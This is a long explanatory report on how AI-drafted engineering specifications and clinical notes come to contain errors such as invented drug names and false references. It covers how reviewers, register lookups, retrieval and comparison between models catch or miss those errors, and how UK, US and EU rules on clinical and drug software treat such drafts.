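Many of the numbers engineers need are in tables, and the models tested in *AECBench* did worst on questions about tables, considering how simple those questions were. On average, they correctly answered 69% of questions about rules written as text, but only 45% of questions about rules in tables. Random guessing would get 25% right.

A question about minimum concrete cover, the layer that protects steel reinforcement from corrosion, shows why tables are difficult. The beam is in a particular environment, and its concrete is grade C25 or lower. The table gives 35 mm, but a note below it adds 5 mm for concrete this weak, so the answer is 40 mm. The model in the example, answering from memory, chose 30 mm. An engineer who found the right cell but skipped the note would answer 35 mm, which is also wrong.

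Liang and colleagues then repeated the table questions with the information supplied in two ways. In one, GPT-4.1 converted a picture of the table into HTML, the format of web pages, which keeps the rows and columns. In the other, experts described the table's content in ordinary sentences. The averages for the nine models were:

| Type of question | Rule in text, from memory | Rule in a table, from memory | Table supplied as HTML | Table described by experts |
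|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a rule requires | 69% | 45% | 73% | 99% |
| Which design decision complies | 69% | 41% | 68% | 87% |

Supplying the table helped every model. On the first type of question, for example, GPT-4o scored 44% without the table, 75% with the HTML version, and 98% with the experts' description. So most of the failures without the table happened because the model didn't have the value.

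The 99% is weak evidence of how well models read tables, because the experts had already done much of the reading. For the beam, their description gave the 35 mm that applied to it and the note about weaker concrete, so the model only had to add 5 mm. The HTML condition is closer to what an engineer gets by uploading a standard, and more than a quarter of the answers in that condition were wrong. Some of these errors came from the conversion, which often failed to reproduce cells that span several rows or columns.

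Research suggests that models also misread tables that arrive intact. *MMTU* (2025) lists misaligned rows and columns, merged cells and very long tables among the typical causes of error. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026) treats misquoting supplied values as a separate type of error, which can occur mid-calculation. Neither paper used engineering codes, but tables in those codes have many merged cells.

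All nine models in *AECBench* date from 2024 or 2025, and current models would very likely score higher. The gap between answering from memory and answering with the document supplied should shrink more slowly for obscure tables, because their values rarely appear in the training text.

### Supplying the standard

An engineer can't paste a whole building code into every question, so most products search it first. The software splits the code into passages, finds those that best match the question and gives them to the model, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The answer depends on whether the search finds the right passage. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models and Evaluating Retrieval Methods for Improved Question Answering* (Aqib, Hamza and colleagues, 2025) compared six search methods on 1,436 questions from Canada's National Building Code. Elasticsearch, which looks mainly for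 matching words, did better than methods that compare meanings, perhaps because codes use technical terms consistently.

They judged each passage by how similar it was to the correct one, measured with BERTScore. A passage about a slightly different building or material can score high and still give the wrong rule. Qiu and colleagues found no significant correlation between BERTScore and their experts' accuracy ratings, although they scored answers rather than passages.

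The way software splits a design code into passages also matters. *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (2026) describes a system that searches China's concrete and steel codes when a design fails a detailing check, then adds the code number, clause number and an excerpt to the record of the fault. This approach is sound because the reference comes from the document and the engineer can read the text beside it. But the system splits any passage longer than 400 characters at line breaks, with an overlap of only 50 characters. The concrete cover table comes from the same concrete code, and such a split could separate the 35 mm value from the note that raises it to 40 mm.

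Models can also invent references to parts of a document they have been given. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), a model answering questions about scholarly papers cited table 19 of a paper with four tables, and page 13 of a ten-page article.

ASTM International's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy*, as it stood in May 2025, banned users from entering ASTM standards into any AI tool and said ASTM could suspend the access of those who did. Under that policy, an engineer drafting the insulation specification could not have given the tool C534 or C921 without ASTM's permission. The model would have to rely on its training for the content of both standards, and the engineer would have to compare the draft with them by hand.

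## How invented names are caught and how they are missed

Comparing a draft with its sources by hand is still the main safeguard for both clinical notes and insulation specifications. Software can help by looking up names in a register, giving the model the source text before it writes, or putting the same question to several models. All of these methods still leave some errors, so a draft's accuracy depends a good deal on how many errors reviewers notice.

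### What reviewers notice

Biro and colleagues measured this in an experiment published in npj Digital Medicine in 2025. They gave 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that the doctor could edit before "sending" it. Four drafts contained planted errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one draft misspelled a medicine's name and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the fourth mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication, for a stomach bug.

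PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports on 20 doctors who reviewed AI drafts containing four errors. Each error was missed by at least 13 of them, and only one doctor corrected all four. The average doctor missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. In a survey afterwards, 90% of the doctors called the drafts trustworthy and 75% called them safe to use.

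Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent a faulty draft unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth must have edited the faulty draft and still left the error in it. A hospital that counts edits to check whether its doctors are reviewing drafts will therefore overestimate how carefully they review them.

The misspelled medicine is the closest of the four to an invented identifier, because a misspelled name usually belongs to no drug. But readers tend to correct a misspelled familiar word without noticing, and some of the doctors may have seen the typo and thought it harmless. An unfamiliar name like dimicillin might stand out more. The result is better evidence of how closely doctors read than of whether they would realise that a drug doesn't exist.

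Errors in real use are probably rarer than four in 18 drafts, which may make them harder to catch. Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound. However, the patients were fictitious, and doctors may take more care over a reply to a patient they know.

Experience helps people catch AI errors, but not enough to rely on. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed an AI had produced. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

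| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

A doctor who doubts a drug name can look it up, whereas rating a mammogram takes judgement. But the doctor has to doubt the name first, and even the most experienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions so often that they misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with them.

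### Why clinicians edit their drafts

For *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, who used an AI scribe made by Abridge. Half worked in primary care and half in other specialties. The researchers showed them examples of edited drafts and asked what had prompted such changes.

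Of the 30, 17 talked about correcting the record, while 26 talked about making the note shorter or more professional and 25 mentioned billing or legal requirements. This may explain how a doctor can edit a draft and leave a false statement in it. A doctor who is cutting a long paragraph or changing "black stool" to "melena" is reading for style, and may not be checking whether the patient said it.

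The clinicians did catch wrong names. Several said the scribe misspelled less common medicines, including drugs for chemotherapy infusions, and one said it recognised the same drug inconsistently within a consultation. Specialists know these names better than general readers do, so if an oncologist signs a note without noticing a misspelling, the family doctor who reads it later is less likely to catch it.

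One specialist described a draft that gave the wrong reason for a prescription. The specialist prescribes certain medicines for an overactive bladder, but the draft presented them as a treatment for recurrent urinary infections, which made the prescription look inappropriate. The drug name was correct and the patient was taking the drug, so only someone who knew why the specialist had prescribed it could see the mistake. Other drafts recorded a spouse's transplant as the patient's, or included a conversation about another patient's chemotherapy that took place when a nurse came into the room.

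Scribes also recorded diagnoses as definite when the clinician had said "possibly." This change is easy to overlook because every medical term in the sentence is one the clinician used.

These interviews can't show how many errors get through, because clinicians can only describe the ones they noticed. The participants came from a single institution, and most had used the scribe for more than 50 appointments, so the sample leaves out people who had given up on it. Guo and colleagues recommend a standard checklist of what to verify in a draft, which would at least separate checking facts from improving the prose.

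Other studies suggest what such a checklist should contain. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* found that scribes most often left out the patient's social circumstances and worries, normal findings, and reported symptoms. Asgari and colleagues found the most major hallucinations in the treatment plan.

A reviewer also needs the source. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, an AI summary of a simulated patient record stated that a doctor had increased the patient's diabetes medication because the condition was getting worse. A clinician checked the full record and found that the doctor had raised the metformin dose because the patient tolerated it, before anyone had repeated the blood test. The invented reason is medically plausible, and nobody could have spotted it from the summary alone.

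This kind of checking takes up time that the software is meant to save. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that doctors may spend longer editing a draft than writing the message themselves. The researchers compared AI replies with real ones and analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care doctors. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, reports that clinicians in real-world pilots nearly always had to edit the drafts and that measured time savings were inconsistent. A clinic that expects to save several minutes per note is in effect asking its doctors to check less.

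Ontario's Auditor General proposed a mandatory attestation, and professional rules generally make the signer responsible for the content, but neither makes errors easier to see. A useful trial would plant errors in drafts, give some reviewers a checklist or a warning, and count the errors each group found. Nobody appears to have published such a trial for AI-drafted notes or specifications, so the value of Guo and colleagues' checklist is still unknown.

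### Looking names up in a register

Software is much better than a tired reader at checking whether a name exists. The usual register for drugs in the United States is RxNorm, which the National Library of Medicine maintains. It gives each drug a code and links that code to ingredients, strengths, forms and brand names. The UK's National Health Service has a similar dictionary of medicines and devices, called dm+d. Standards bodies publish catalogues that give the number, title, edition and status of each standard, including whether the body has withdrawn it.

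Lookup software first finds the strings in the draft that appear to be names. It converts variants to a common form, so that "BS EN ISO 9001:2015" and "ISO 9001:2015" lead to the same document, and then searches the register. If there is no match, it flags the name for the reviewer.

When doctors prescribe electronically, they normally choose the drug from a list based on such a dictionary, so they can't order dimicillin. But a clinical note is mostly free text. A drug name in it has no code attached, and the record system will store it whether or not the drug exists. The same is true of a reply to a patient, such as the one with the misspelled medicine, and of a specification typed in a word processor. Software can still look up names in free text, but somebody has to add that check, and it has to recognise which words are meant as names, so it can miss a mishearing like "plantenzorg".

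Misspellings also complicate checking. Software that requires an exact match flags every typo, but software that accepts near matches may replace an invented drug name with a real one. The invented name "dimicillin", for example, differs by three letters from both ampicillin and temocillin, which are real antibiotics. It is safer for the software to show the reviewer the possible matches and leave the draft unchanged until they choose.

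A missing entry also doesn't prove that a name is false. The patient may be taking an experimental drug, or a brand bought abroad that isn't in the national dictionary. A person needs to look into these cases, and reviewers who saw too many false alarms would learn to ignore the flags.

The largest demonstration of the method is an audit of references in nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026, which Maxim Topaz and colleagues described in a letter to The Lancet. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* explains that the team counted a reference as fabricated if they could not find its title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex or Google Scholar. They used AI to separate fabrications from real titles that were abbreviated or oddly formatted.

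An analysis of PubMed-indexed papers found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million, in 2,810 papers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* reports that one paper in 2,828 had at least one in 2023, rising to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The widely reported twelvefold increase is in fabricated references per published paper, while the share of papers affected rose about tenfold.

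Topaz and colleagues think language models are the likely cause, because the increase began in mid-2024, about when papers written with ChatGPT would have started to appear in large numbers. They don't exclude other causes, such as more activity by paper mills, businesses that sell fake research. Authors, peer reviewers and editors all missed the false references. These suited the subject of the paper and named real researchers, so readers had little reason to suspect them. In one urology paper, 18 of the 30 references checked were fabricated. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers by the time of the audit.

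A reader who tries to obtain a reference can discover without special software that it doesn't exist. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes how a colleague of Jessica Waite, a hospital librarian in England, couldn't find two articles cited in a paper about bowel surgery. Waite opened the journal issues where they should have been and found different articles there. Her check took little expertise, but it happened only because somebody wanted to read the articles.

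The estimate of one in 277 covers only invented references. The audit would miss a paper that cites a real article for a claim that isn't in it. Checks for invented names in medicine and engineering have the same limit. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* gives the example of an AI summary that described a patient's moderate aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, as "severe". Checking the summary against a dictionary of medical terms would miss this error, because "severe" and "aortic stenosis" are both real terms.

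A better lookup can help with some of these errors by showing the register's entry for each match. If the software prints a standard's title beside the citation, an engineer can see that ASTM C921 is about jacketing materials without having memorised it. A drug dictionary could show that solifenacin is a bladder drug, or flag a 5,000 mg paracetamol tablet as one that nobody makes. The reviewer still has to judge whether the match fits the sentence.

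### How much a lookup saves

Suppose a long specification has 200 citations, of which four are invented and six are misapplied. The lookup flags all four invented ones and the engineer removes them. The reviewer then catches a share r of whatever errors remain, so the expected number left is:

with lookup: 6 × (1 − r)

without lookup: 10 × (1 − r)

If r is 60%, the reviewer misses four errors without the lookup and 2.4 with it. The table also shows results for a reviewer who does as badly as the doctors in the planted-error experiment and for one who does much better than 60%. The last column assumes that the reviewer catches or misses each error independently.

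| Share of errors the reviewer catches | Errors left, reviewer alone | Errors left, lookup and reviewer | Chance of at least one error left after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 6.7 | 4.0 | over 99% |
| 60% | 4.0 | 2.4 | 95% |
| 90% | 1.0 | 0.6 | 47% |

The lookup removes 40% of the expected errors whatever the reviewer does, because four of the ten were invented. It helps much less when the whole document has to be right, because the reviewer would still have to catch about 98% of the misapplied citations to have a 90% chance of leaving no errors.

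The calculation also assumes that the reviewer is equally careful with and without the lookup. They might catch more errors with it, since they no longer spend time on whether a standard exists, or they might relax on seeing 196 citations marked as found. If their detection rate fell from 60% to a third, four errors would remain, the same number as with no lookup. The label on a matched citation should therefore be something like "exists" rather than "verified".

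How many errors a lookup removes also depends on the model. A leading model seldom invents a section number, so its drafts may contain no invented citations to remove. A lookup would remove many more from the drafts of the small models that invented most of the false Thai laws described earlier. It is worth running in both cases because it is quick and takes little effort, but an office can't assume that it removes 40% of the errors in its own drafts.

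### Giving the model the source

A register can only be used to check a name after the model has written it. Retrieval is meant to prevent the error by giving the model relevant documents beforehand. Every model in the tests on Chinese building codes did better when given the table, and the Australian medication scribe was much more accurate when shown the packaging.

Retrieval also makes review easier if the draft includes the passage it relies on, because the reviewer can compare the two without having to find the source. But the method depends on the source being right. If the software searches the open web, it can replace the model's own false statement with one from a website.

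Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, showed how easily this can happen by inventing an eye condition called bixonimania. She said on Scientific American's podcast, quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, that she got the idea from teaching students about language models and finding that few understood where the training data came from. She wanted a case that "leaves breadcrumbs throughout the whole system".

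Her team published two blog posts in early 2024, then two papers on a preprint server, a site where researchers post studies before peer review. According to the papers, blue light from screens caused bixonimania. The papers also contained jokes that should have shown they were fake. The lead author's name translates roughly as "lying loser", and the acknowledgements thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. At least one paper included an explicit statement that it was made up. The disease's name was also a clue, according to Hindustan Times' *The fake disease that fooled AI*, because "-mania" is an ending for psychiatric conditions and no real eye disease would have it.

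In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot described the invented disease bixonimania as a rare condition, and Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light. Perplexity, an AI search engine, gave its prevalence as one person in 90,000. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched it.

The timing of the experiment suggests that web search had at least as much to do with the results as training data, which most reports emphasise. Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed* dates the first paper to 26 April 2024, so many of the April answers probably relied on blog posts that were only weeks old. Developers usually take months to train and release a model, whereas a search can find a new page within days. False-premise acceptance can't explain every answer either, because some users had asked only about discoloured eyelids and blue light, without mentioning bixonimania,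 so the systems must have got the name from somewhere else.

*‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers at a medical institute in India then cited the preprints in an article in Cureus, a peer-reviewed journal. Their article described bixonimania as an emerging form of periorbital melanosis, a darkening of the skin around the eyes. The journal retracted the article only after Nature contacted it. Futurism quotes the retraction notice, which mentions three irrelevant references, "including one reference to a fictitious disease".

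The lookup that Topaz and colleagues used might well have passed this citation, because the paper it pointed to existed. According to the preprint server's record, *Bixonimania*, by the fictitious Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024), stayed online from 6 May 2024 until 10 April 2026. A search for the disease in a medical classification would have found nothing. A register is therefore useful as a check only if somebody controls what goes into it. People can post almost anything to a preprint server, and Osmanovic Thunström herself compares preprints to tabloids.

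Chatbots' answers about bixonimania have since become more sceptical. In March 2026, ChatGPT's answer to Nature described the condition as probably made up or on the fringe of medicine, though Perplexity's still called it an emerging disease. About a month after Nature's April article, ChatGPT's answer to a Hindustan Times columnist was that it didn't recognise the term. This is weak evidence of a general improvement, since by then many online articles had explained that bixonimania was a hoax. A better test would use an invented disease that no journalist had written about.

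A drafting tool should therefore search a controlled source, such as a hospital's own list of medicines or the published standard. This may be harder for engineers, because many standards are behind a paywall and a web search will return other people's descriptions of them, which can be wrong even when experts wrote them. The National Insulation Association's review of the AI-written specification apparently gives the wrong type number for tubular foam, and a model that found the article could copy that number into a draft.

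### Asking several models

A user without access to a good source can compare the answers of several models. Engineers debated this on a system-safety mailing list in July 2025. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Chambers (2025) argued that hallucinations are not a serious problem in everyday questions because the user can put the same prompt to at least three AI systems. His own questions included how to put a rented Citroën into reverse and which trains to take to Monet's house. He had also asked for a plain-language version of an MRI report, but he planned to ask his oncologist too at an upcoming appointment.

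Jones (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, replied that people who use language models to save time are less likely to compare answers from several models. He pointed to lawyers who had filed invented citations, and to a general habit of treating computer output as accurate. He also noted that models leave things out, and that comparing their answers may not reveal these omissions.

Jones is probably right about habits, although software could run the comparison automatically. The harder problem is that the models may make the same mistakes. Suppose three models each get 10% of citations wrong. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong on only 0.1% of citations, or an average of 0.2 in a list of 200. But if three in ten of each model's errors have a cause that affects all three models, all three will be wrong on about 3% of citations, or six in the same list.

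The experiments so far suggest that whether an invented name is caught depends on why the model is wrong. When nothing in the question points to an answer, models tend to guess differently. Three popular models asked to expand "PGGB" gave three different wrong answers, so anyone who compared them would have known there was a problem.

When the prompt or a shared source points to a particular wrong answer, models tend to agree on it. The ending of "dimicillin" led models from both Google and Meta to describe an antibiotic. Three GPT-4 models all complied with the illogical requests about brand and generic names, though models from the same developer might be expected to behave alike. Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and ChatGPT all treated the invented disease bixonimania as real. None of these studies was designed to measure how strongly models' errors are correlated, so they don't provide a figure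 to replace the three in ten above.

Disagreement between models is a good reason to open the source, which is usually still worth opening when they agree. Checking a register is a quicker and more reliable way to find out whether a drug or standard exists than comparing three models. Comparison is more useful for things no register lists, such as what a clause requires, where it can at least help an engineer decide which of 200 citations to read first.

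## What clinical and medicines rules require before a draft is used

Regulators wrote most of the rules for clinical software before hospitals had AI scribes, and few of those rules mention invented names. The rules apply to the company that makes the software, the hospital that installs it and the professional who approves the result. Some are law and others only guidance, and two of the most detailed were still drafts in 2026.

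### Two safety standards in England

The National Health Service (NHS) in England has two clinical safety standards for health software. DCB0129 applies to the maker, and DCB0160 applies to the organisation that deploys the software, such as a hospital trust or a GP practice. Both require the organisation to appoint a clinical safety officer and keep a hazard log, which lists the ways the software could harm a patient and what the organisation has done about each. The organisation must also set out its evidence in a safety case. DCB0160 has applied since 1 July 2018, according to NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018).

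NHS England calls both standards "mandatory" in its *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, a consultation that closed on 11 September 2026. Their legal force is a little weaker, because health bodies must "have regard to" the current versions, according to the supporting information, and so can depart from them for a good reason. Parliament has since changed the duty to "must comply" and made it possible to bind IT suppliers too, but NHS England expects to use these powers only for future versions. In practice, suppliers already have little choice, since the NHS tells developers that health organisations can't use a product that fails DCB0129.

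NHS England also concedes that the standards don't adequately address AI and ambient voice tools. Its 11 focus groups of manufacturers, care providers and safety officers wanted to keep the standards compulsory but considered current enforcement methods insufficient.

The two standards depend on the maker sharing its assessment of the scribe's general risks with the hospital, which then assesses the risks in its own clinics. Grimes and Oskrochi (2025), in *The NHS's digital blind spot*, complain that manufacturers provide minimal documentation and leave the deploying organisations to work out the rest.

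NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, now in its second version, says that a trust should complete the DCB0160 documents, train its staff, and make sure that users review and approve a draft before anyone acts on it. Pilots can last up to four months, and suppliers must still meet the same requirements.

Under the guidance, a scribe that uses generative AI to summarise a transcript probably counts as a medical device, while one that only produces the transcript probably doesn't, because a qualified user can easily verify the text. Suppliers on NHS England's national register must have at least a Class 1 registration with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK's device regulator. Makers of devices in this lowest class generally assess their own products, so the registration is not evidence that an outsider has tested the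 scribe.

Suppliers also certify their own entries in the national register. NHS England makes only preliminary checks that an entry is complete, and it endorses none of the products. It tells trusts to assess a scribe's device status independently rather than rely on the supplier's declaration. The register should save a trust some paperwork, but a trust that treated it as proof of accuracy would repeat Supply Ontario's mistake.

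### A hazard-log entry for a wrong drug name

NHS England plans to publish example hazard logs for scribes during 2026 and 2027, according to its *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings*. The entry below is a made-up example for an outpatient clinic.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The signed note names a drug that does not exist, or a real drug that the patient does not take |
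| Causes | The scribe mishears a name, or the language model supplies a wrong one, and the doctor approves the draft without noticing |
| Harm | A later prescriber continues the wrong drug, misses an interaction or leaves out a treatment that the patient needs |
| Severity | Major: one patient could die or suffer permanent harm |
| Likelihood with review alone | Medium: about 16 wrong names a week reach the record, though few should lead to serious harm |
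| Further controls | Software highlights any drug that is not in the patient's coded records. Staff prescribe from the coded list and never from the note. The clinic audits signed notes against recordings |
| Likelihood with all controls | Low: about five wrong names a week reach the record |
| Remaining risk | Major severity, low likelihood. Acceptable only if further reduction is impractical. Reassess after every software update |
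| Who signs | The clinical safety officer approves the entry, and a senior manager accepts the remaining risk |

The figures of 16 and five come from a calculation. Suppose the clinic produces 400 notes a week, each naming three medicines, which gives N = 1,200 drug names. If the scribe gets e = 2% of them wrong, roughly the error rate for medication names in the Australian test with smart glasses, there are 24 wrong names a week. If the doctors catch a third of those, about the same share as in the planted-error experiment, 16 remain.

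The clinic then adds software that compares each drug in the draft with the patient's coded medication list and any prescription issued that day, and highlights the ones that match neither. Let f be the share of wrong names it highlights, a the share of highlighted errors that the doctor corrects, and r the share of the other errors that the doctor catches:

wrong names left = N × e × [f × (1 − a) + (1 − f) × (1 − r)]

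If f is five sixths, a is 90% and r is one third, about five wrong names remain. The values of f and a are guesses that a real clinic would have to replace with measurements from its pilot. Comparing names with the patient's records should catch more wrong names than checking them against a national drug register, because most of the 24 names are likely to be real drugs. It will still miss a wrong drug that is already in the patient's record, and it will raise false alarms about medicines bought without a prescription.

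The likelihood rating in the log is for harm, which is much less likely than an error, so it can be "low" even though five wrong names a week reach the record. The severity rating stays at "major" because the controls make errors rarer without making each one less dangerous.

The method's weak point is that a team can move an entry from "medium" to "low" on its own judgement. The result depends heavily on what the reviewers notice. If the doctors corrected only half of the highlighted errors, about 13 wrong names would remain each week. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, a report on a February 2025 workshop, describes the same gap in current risk frameworks, which don't account for how well users can detect hallucinations. The report is not formal MHRA policy.

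### When drafting software is a device in the United States

Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang (2025) explain in *Beyond human ears* that most American AI scribes currently operate without specific oversight from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Vendors market the main products as services that comply with health privacy law, and the products often count as administrative tools. Topaz and his colleagues consider this a regulatory gap because the notes directly affect patients' records.

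Software that recommends a diagnosis or treatment gets closer attention. In 2016 Congress excluded decision-support software from the legal definition of a device if it meets four conditions. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the software must not analyse medical images or certain signals. It must also work with medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline, and support the clinician's decision without driving it, according to the CITI Program, an American training provider. The fourth condition matters most for language models. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the software must be intended to let clinicians independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

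If a program recommends ampicillin and shows the relevant passage from the hospital's guideline beside the patient's test result, the doctor can judge whether the guideline and the result support the recommendation. A program that shows only the drug's name gives the doctor no basis for that judgment and would probably count as a device.

A model's own explanation of its answer is a poor substitute for the guideline passage. In the tests with drug names, models rarely mentioned the drug-name ending that their answers depended on, so a doctor who reviewed their explanations would have been checking the wrong reasons.

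The condition also concerns what a doctor is able to do. A program can meet it even if no doctor ever opens the guideline.

These four conditions are law. The FDA interprets them in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance that replaced a 2022 version in January 2026. Like FDA guidance in general, it is not binding. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the FDA issued it without seeking public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size. The guidance doesn't specifically mention AI, although the FDA's commissioner presented it as a way to promote AI innovation.

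The guidance also doesn't regulate clinical practice, as Wireless Life Sciences' *FDA CDS Guidance* (2026) points out. The hospital therefore decides whether to test a scribe, how to train its doctors and whether to audit signed notes. Topaz and colleagues recommend independently testing scribes for accuracy and completeness before wide use and training clinicians to recognise common errors, but the FDA requires neither for a scribe that counts as an administrative tool.

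The FDA may never review an AI scribe that enters the wrong drug in a note, while a program that recommends drugs without showing why may need the agency's clearance even if its recommendations are correct. The scribe's error can do just as much harm as a wrong recommendation if the next doctor prescribes from the note.

### AI in drug submissions

Companies that develop medicines also use AI to produce evidence for regulators. In January 2025, the FDA published a draft framework for AI models used this way, when their output supports a decision about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. Arnold & Porter's *Advancing AI Adoption In Manufacturing Under The Existing FDA & EMA Frameworks* (2026) still described it as a draft in March 2026.

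The framework has seven steps. Suppose a company wants a language model to read patients' notes from a clinical trial and list every antibiotic they took.

1. The company defines the question, here which patients took an antibiotic that could have affected the trial's result.
2. It defines the context of use, meaning exactly what the model does and what other evidence will help to answer the question. In this case a pharmacist might check each list against the prescriptions.
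3. It assesses the model's risk, which depends on how much the model's output influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be.
4. It writes a plan for showing that the output is credible, with test data and performance measures suited to the risk.
5. It carries out the plan.
6. It documents the results and any departures from the plan.
7. It decides whether the model is adequate for that use. If not, it can add other evidence, test more rigorously, add controls, change the model or give up the use.

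Step 3 makes the framework useful for invented names. The company can justify lighter testing if the pharmacist checks every list, because the model then has less influence. If the model's list goes straight into the analysis, an invented name like dimicillin could change which patients count as having taken an antibiotic, so the company would need much stronger evidence.

However, the draft framework does not cover AI used only to write a submission, as long as this doesn't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study. A company that uses a model to tidy a report's prose is therefore outside the framework, but it remains responsible for the report's content.

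In January 2026, the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) also jointly issued ten principles, including a clear context of use and risk-based assessment. EIN Presswire's *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development* describes them as something developers "can consider", so they create no new duties.

### AI in drug manufacturing

The strictest rule already in force on AI drafts comes from manufacturing. In April 2026 the FDA sent a warning letter to a drug manufacturer that had told inspectors it used AI to create product specifications, procedures and master production records. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) reports that the FDA cited 21 CFR 211.22(c) because the company had failed to check that the documents were accurate and complied with the rules. An authorised person in the company's quality unit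 must review and clear any AI output.

National Law Review asks how much review is enough. Companies save little time by using AI if every output needs the same scrutiny, however reliable the tool is. If a well-tested tool needs less, somebody has to decide what counts as well tested. The FDA's letter leaves this open, and staff who may be held responsible for a violation have a strong incentive to check more than necessary.

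European regulators first proposed stricter rules. In July 2025, the EU and PIC/S, an international group of medicines inspectorates, published a draft of *Annex 22*, which would add AI to the EU's rules on good manufacturing practice (GMP). Under the draft, manufacturers should not use generative AI or language models in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. They could use them for other work if qualified staff make sure that each output suits its purpose. Writing a specification for a drug's ingredients would presumably be critical, while drafting a training timetable would not.

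The draft's reason for the ban is that language models are probabilistic, so the same input may produce different outputs. This is a weak reason, because developers can make a model's answers much more consistent without making them true. For example, a model that described the invented drug dimicillin as an antibiotic every time would pass a consistency test.

*Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) gives better reasons why language models fit the draft's requirements poorly. The draft requires test data that the developers never used in training, but nobody outside the developer knows exactly what a commercial model's training text contained. The draft also calls for explanations and confidence scores, but a language model may write its explanation after the fact, and the probability it gives to a word doesn't measure whether the statement is true.

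The ban may not survive. Many respondents to the consultation wanted rules based on the risk of each use instead of a ban on a technology, according to GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations*. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* describes a workshop held on 30 June and 1 July 2026 to collect expert evidence on whether safeguards could make generative AI acceptable. Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* still treats the annex as a draft. As of October 2026, manufacturers therefore have no final Annex 22 to follow, but the existing rules on computerised systems and documentation still apply.

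### European device law and the AI Act

The EU has two layers of law for software used in clinics. Under the Medical Device Regulation, which is already in force, the maker's stated purpose largely decides whether software is a medical device. Software that gives information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa or higher, and an independent body must assess it before sale.

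The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems. AI in a medical device is high-risk if the device needs an independent assessment, so most software in class IIa or above qualifies. A scribe that suggests a treatment would probably have to meet both the medical device rules and these added duties, while a tool that only transcribes speech would probably be neither a medical device nor high-risk. A summarising scribe is harder to classify, because it does more than store or transmit text but its maker can describe its purpose as record-keeping.

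The Act's high-risk duties don't apply yet because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026, the National Law Review reported that month. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as triage of emergency patients, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Until then, a hospital can't expect the maker of an AI scribe to have the documents that the Act will require.

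The Act also has transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with AI. The European Commission published guidelines on these duties in July 2026, which may apply to some healthcare products, according to RAPS's *European Commission publishes guideline on transparency obligations under AI Act*. Labelling text as AI-written may encourage readers to check it, but does not show whether the drug names are right.

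### What counts as evidence

The rules differ a good deal in what a maker or hospital has to show.

| Rule | Status in October 2026 | Test data and acceptance limits | Human review | Monitoring and incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCB0129 and DCB0160 | In force; health bodies must have regard to them | Maker and hospital choose them and justify them in the safety case | One control in the hazard log | Hospital monitors and updates the log |
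| NHS England's scribe guidance | Guidance | Hospital asks the supplier for error rates and sets accuracy measures | User approves every output | Hospital runs its own audits and reports concerns to the MHRA and the NHS incident service |
| FDA's decision-support guidance | Final but not binding; the four conditions are law | None for exempt software | Clinician must be able to review the basis | None for exempt software |
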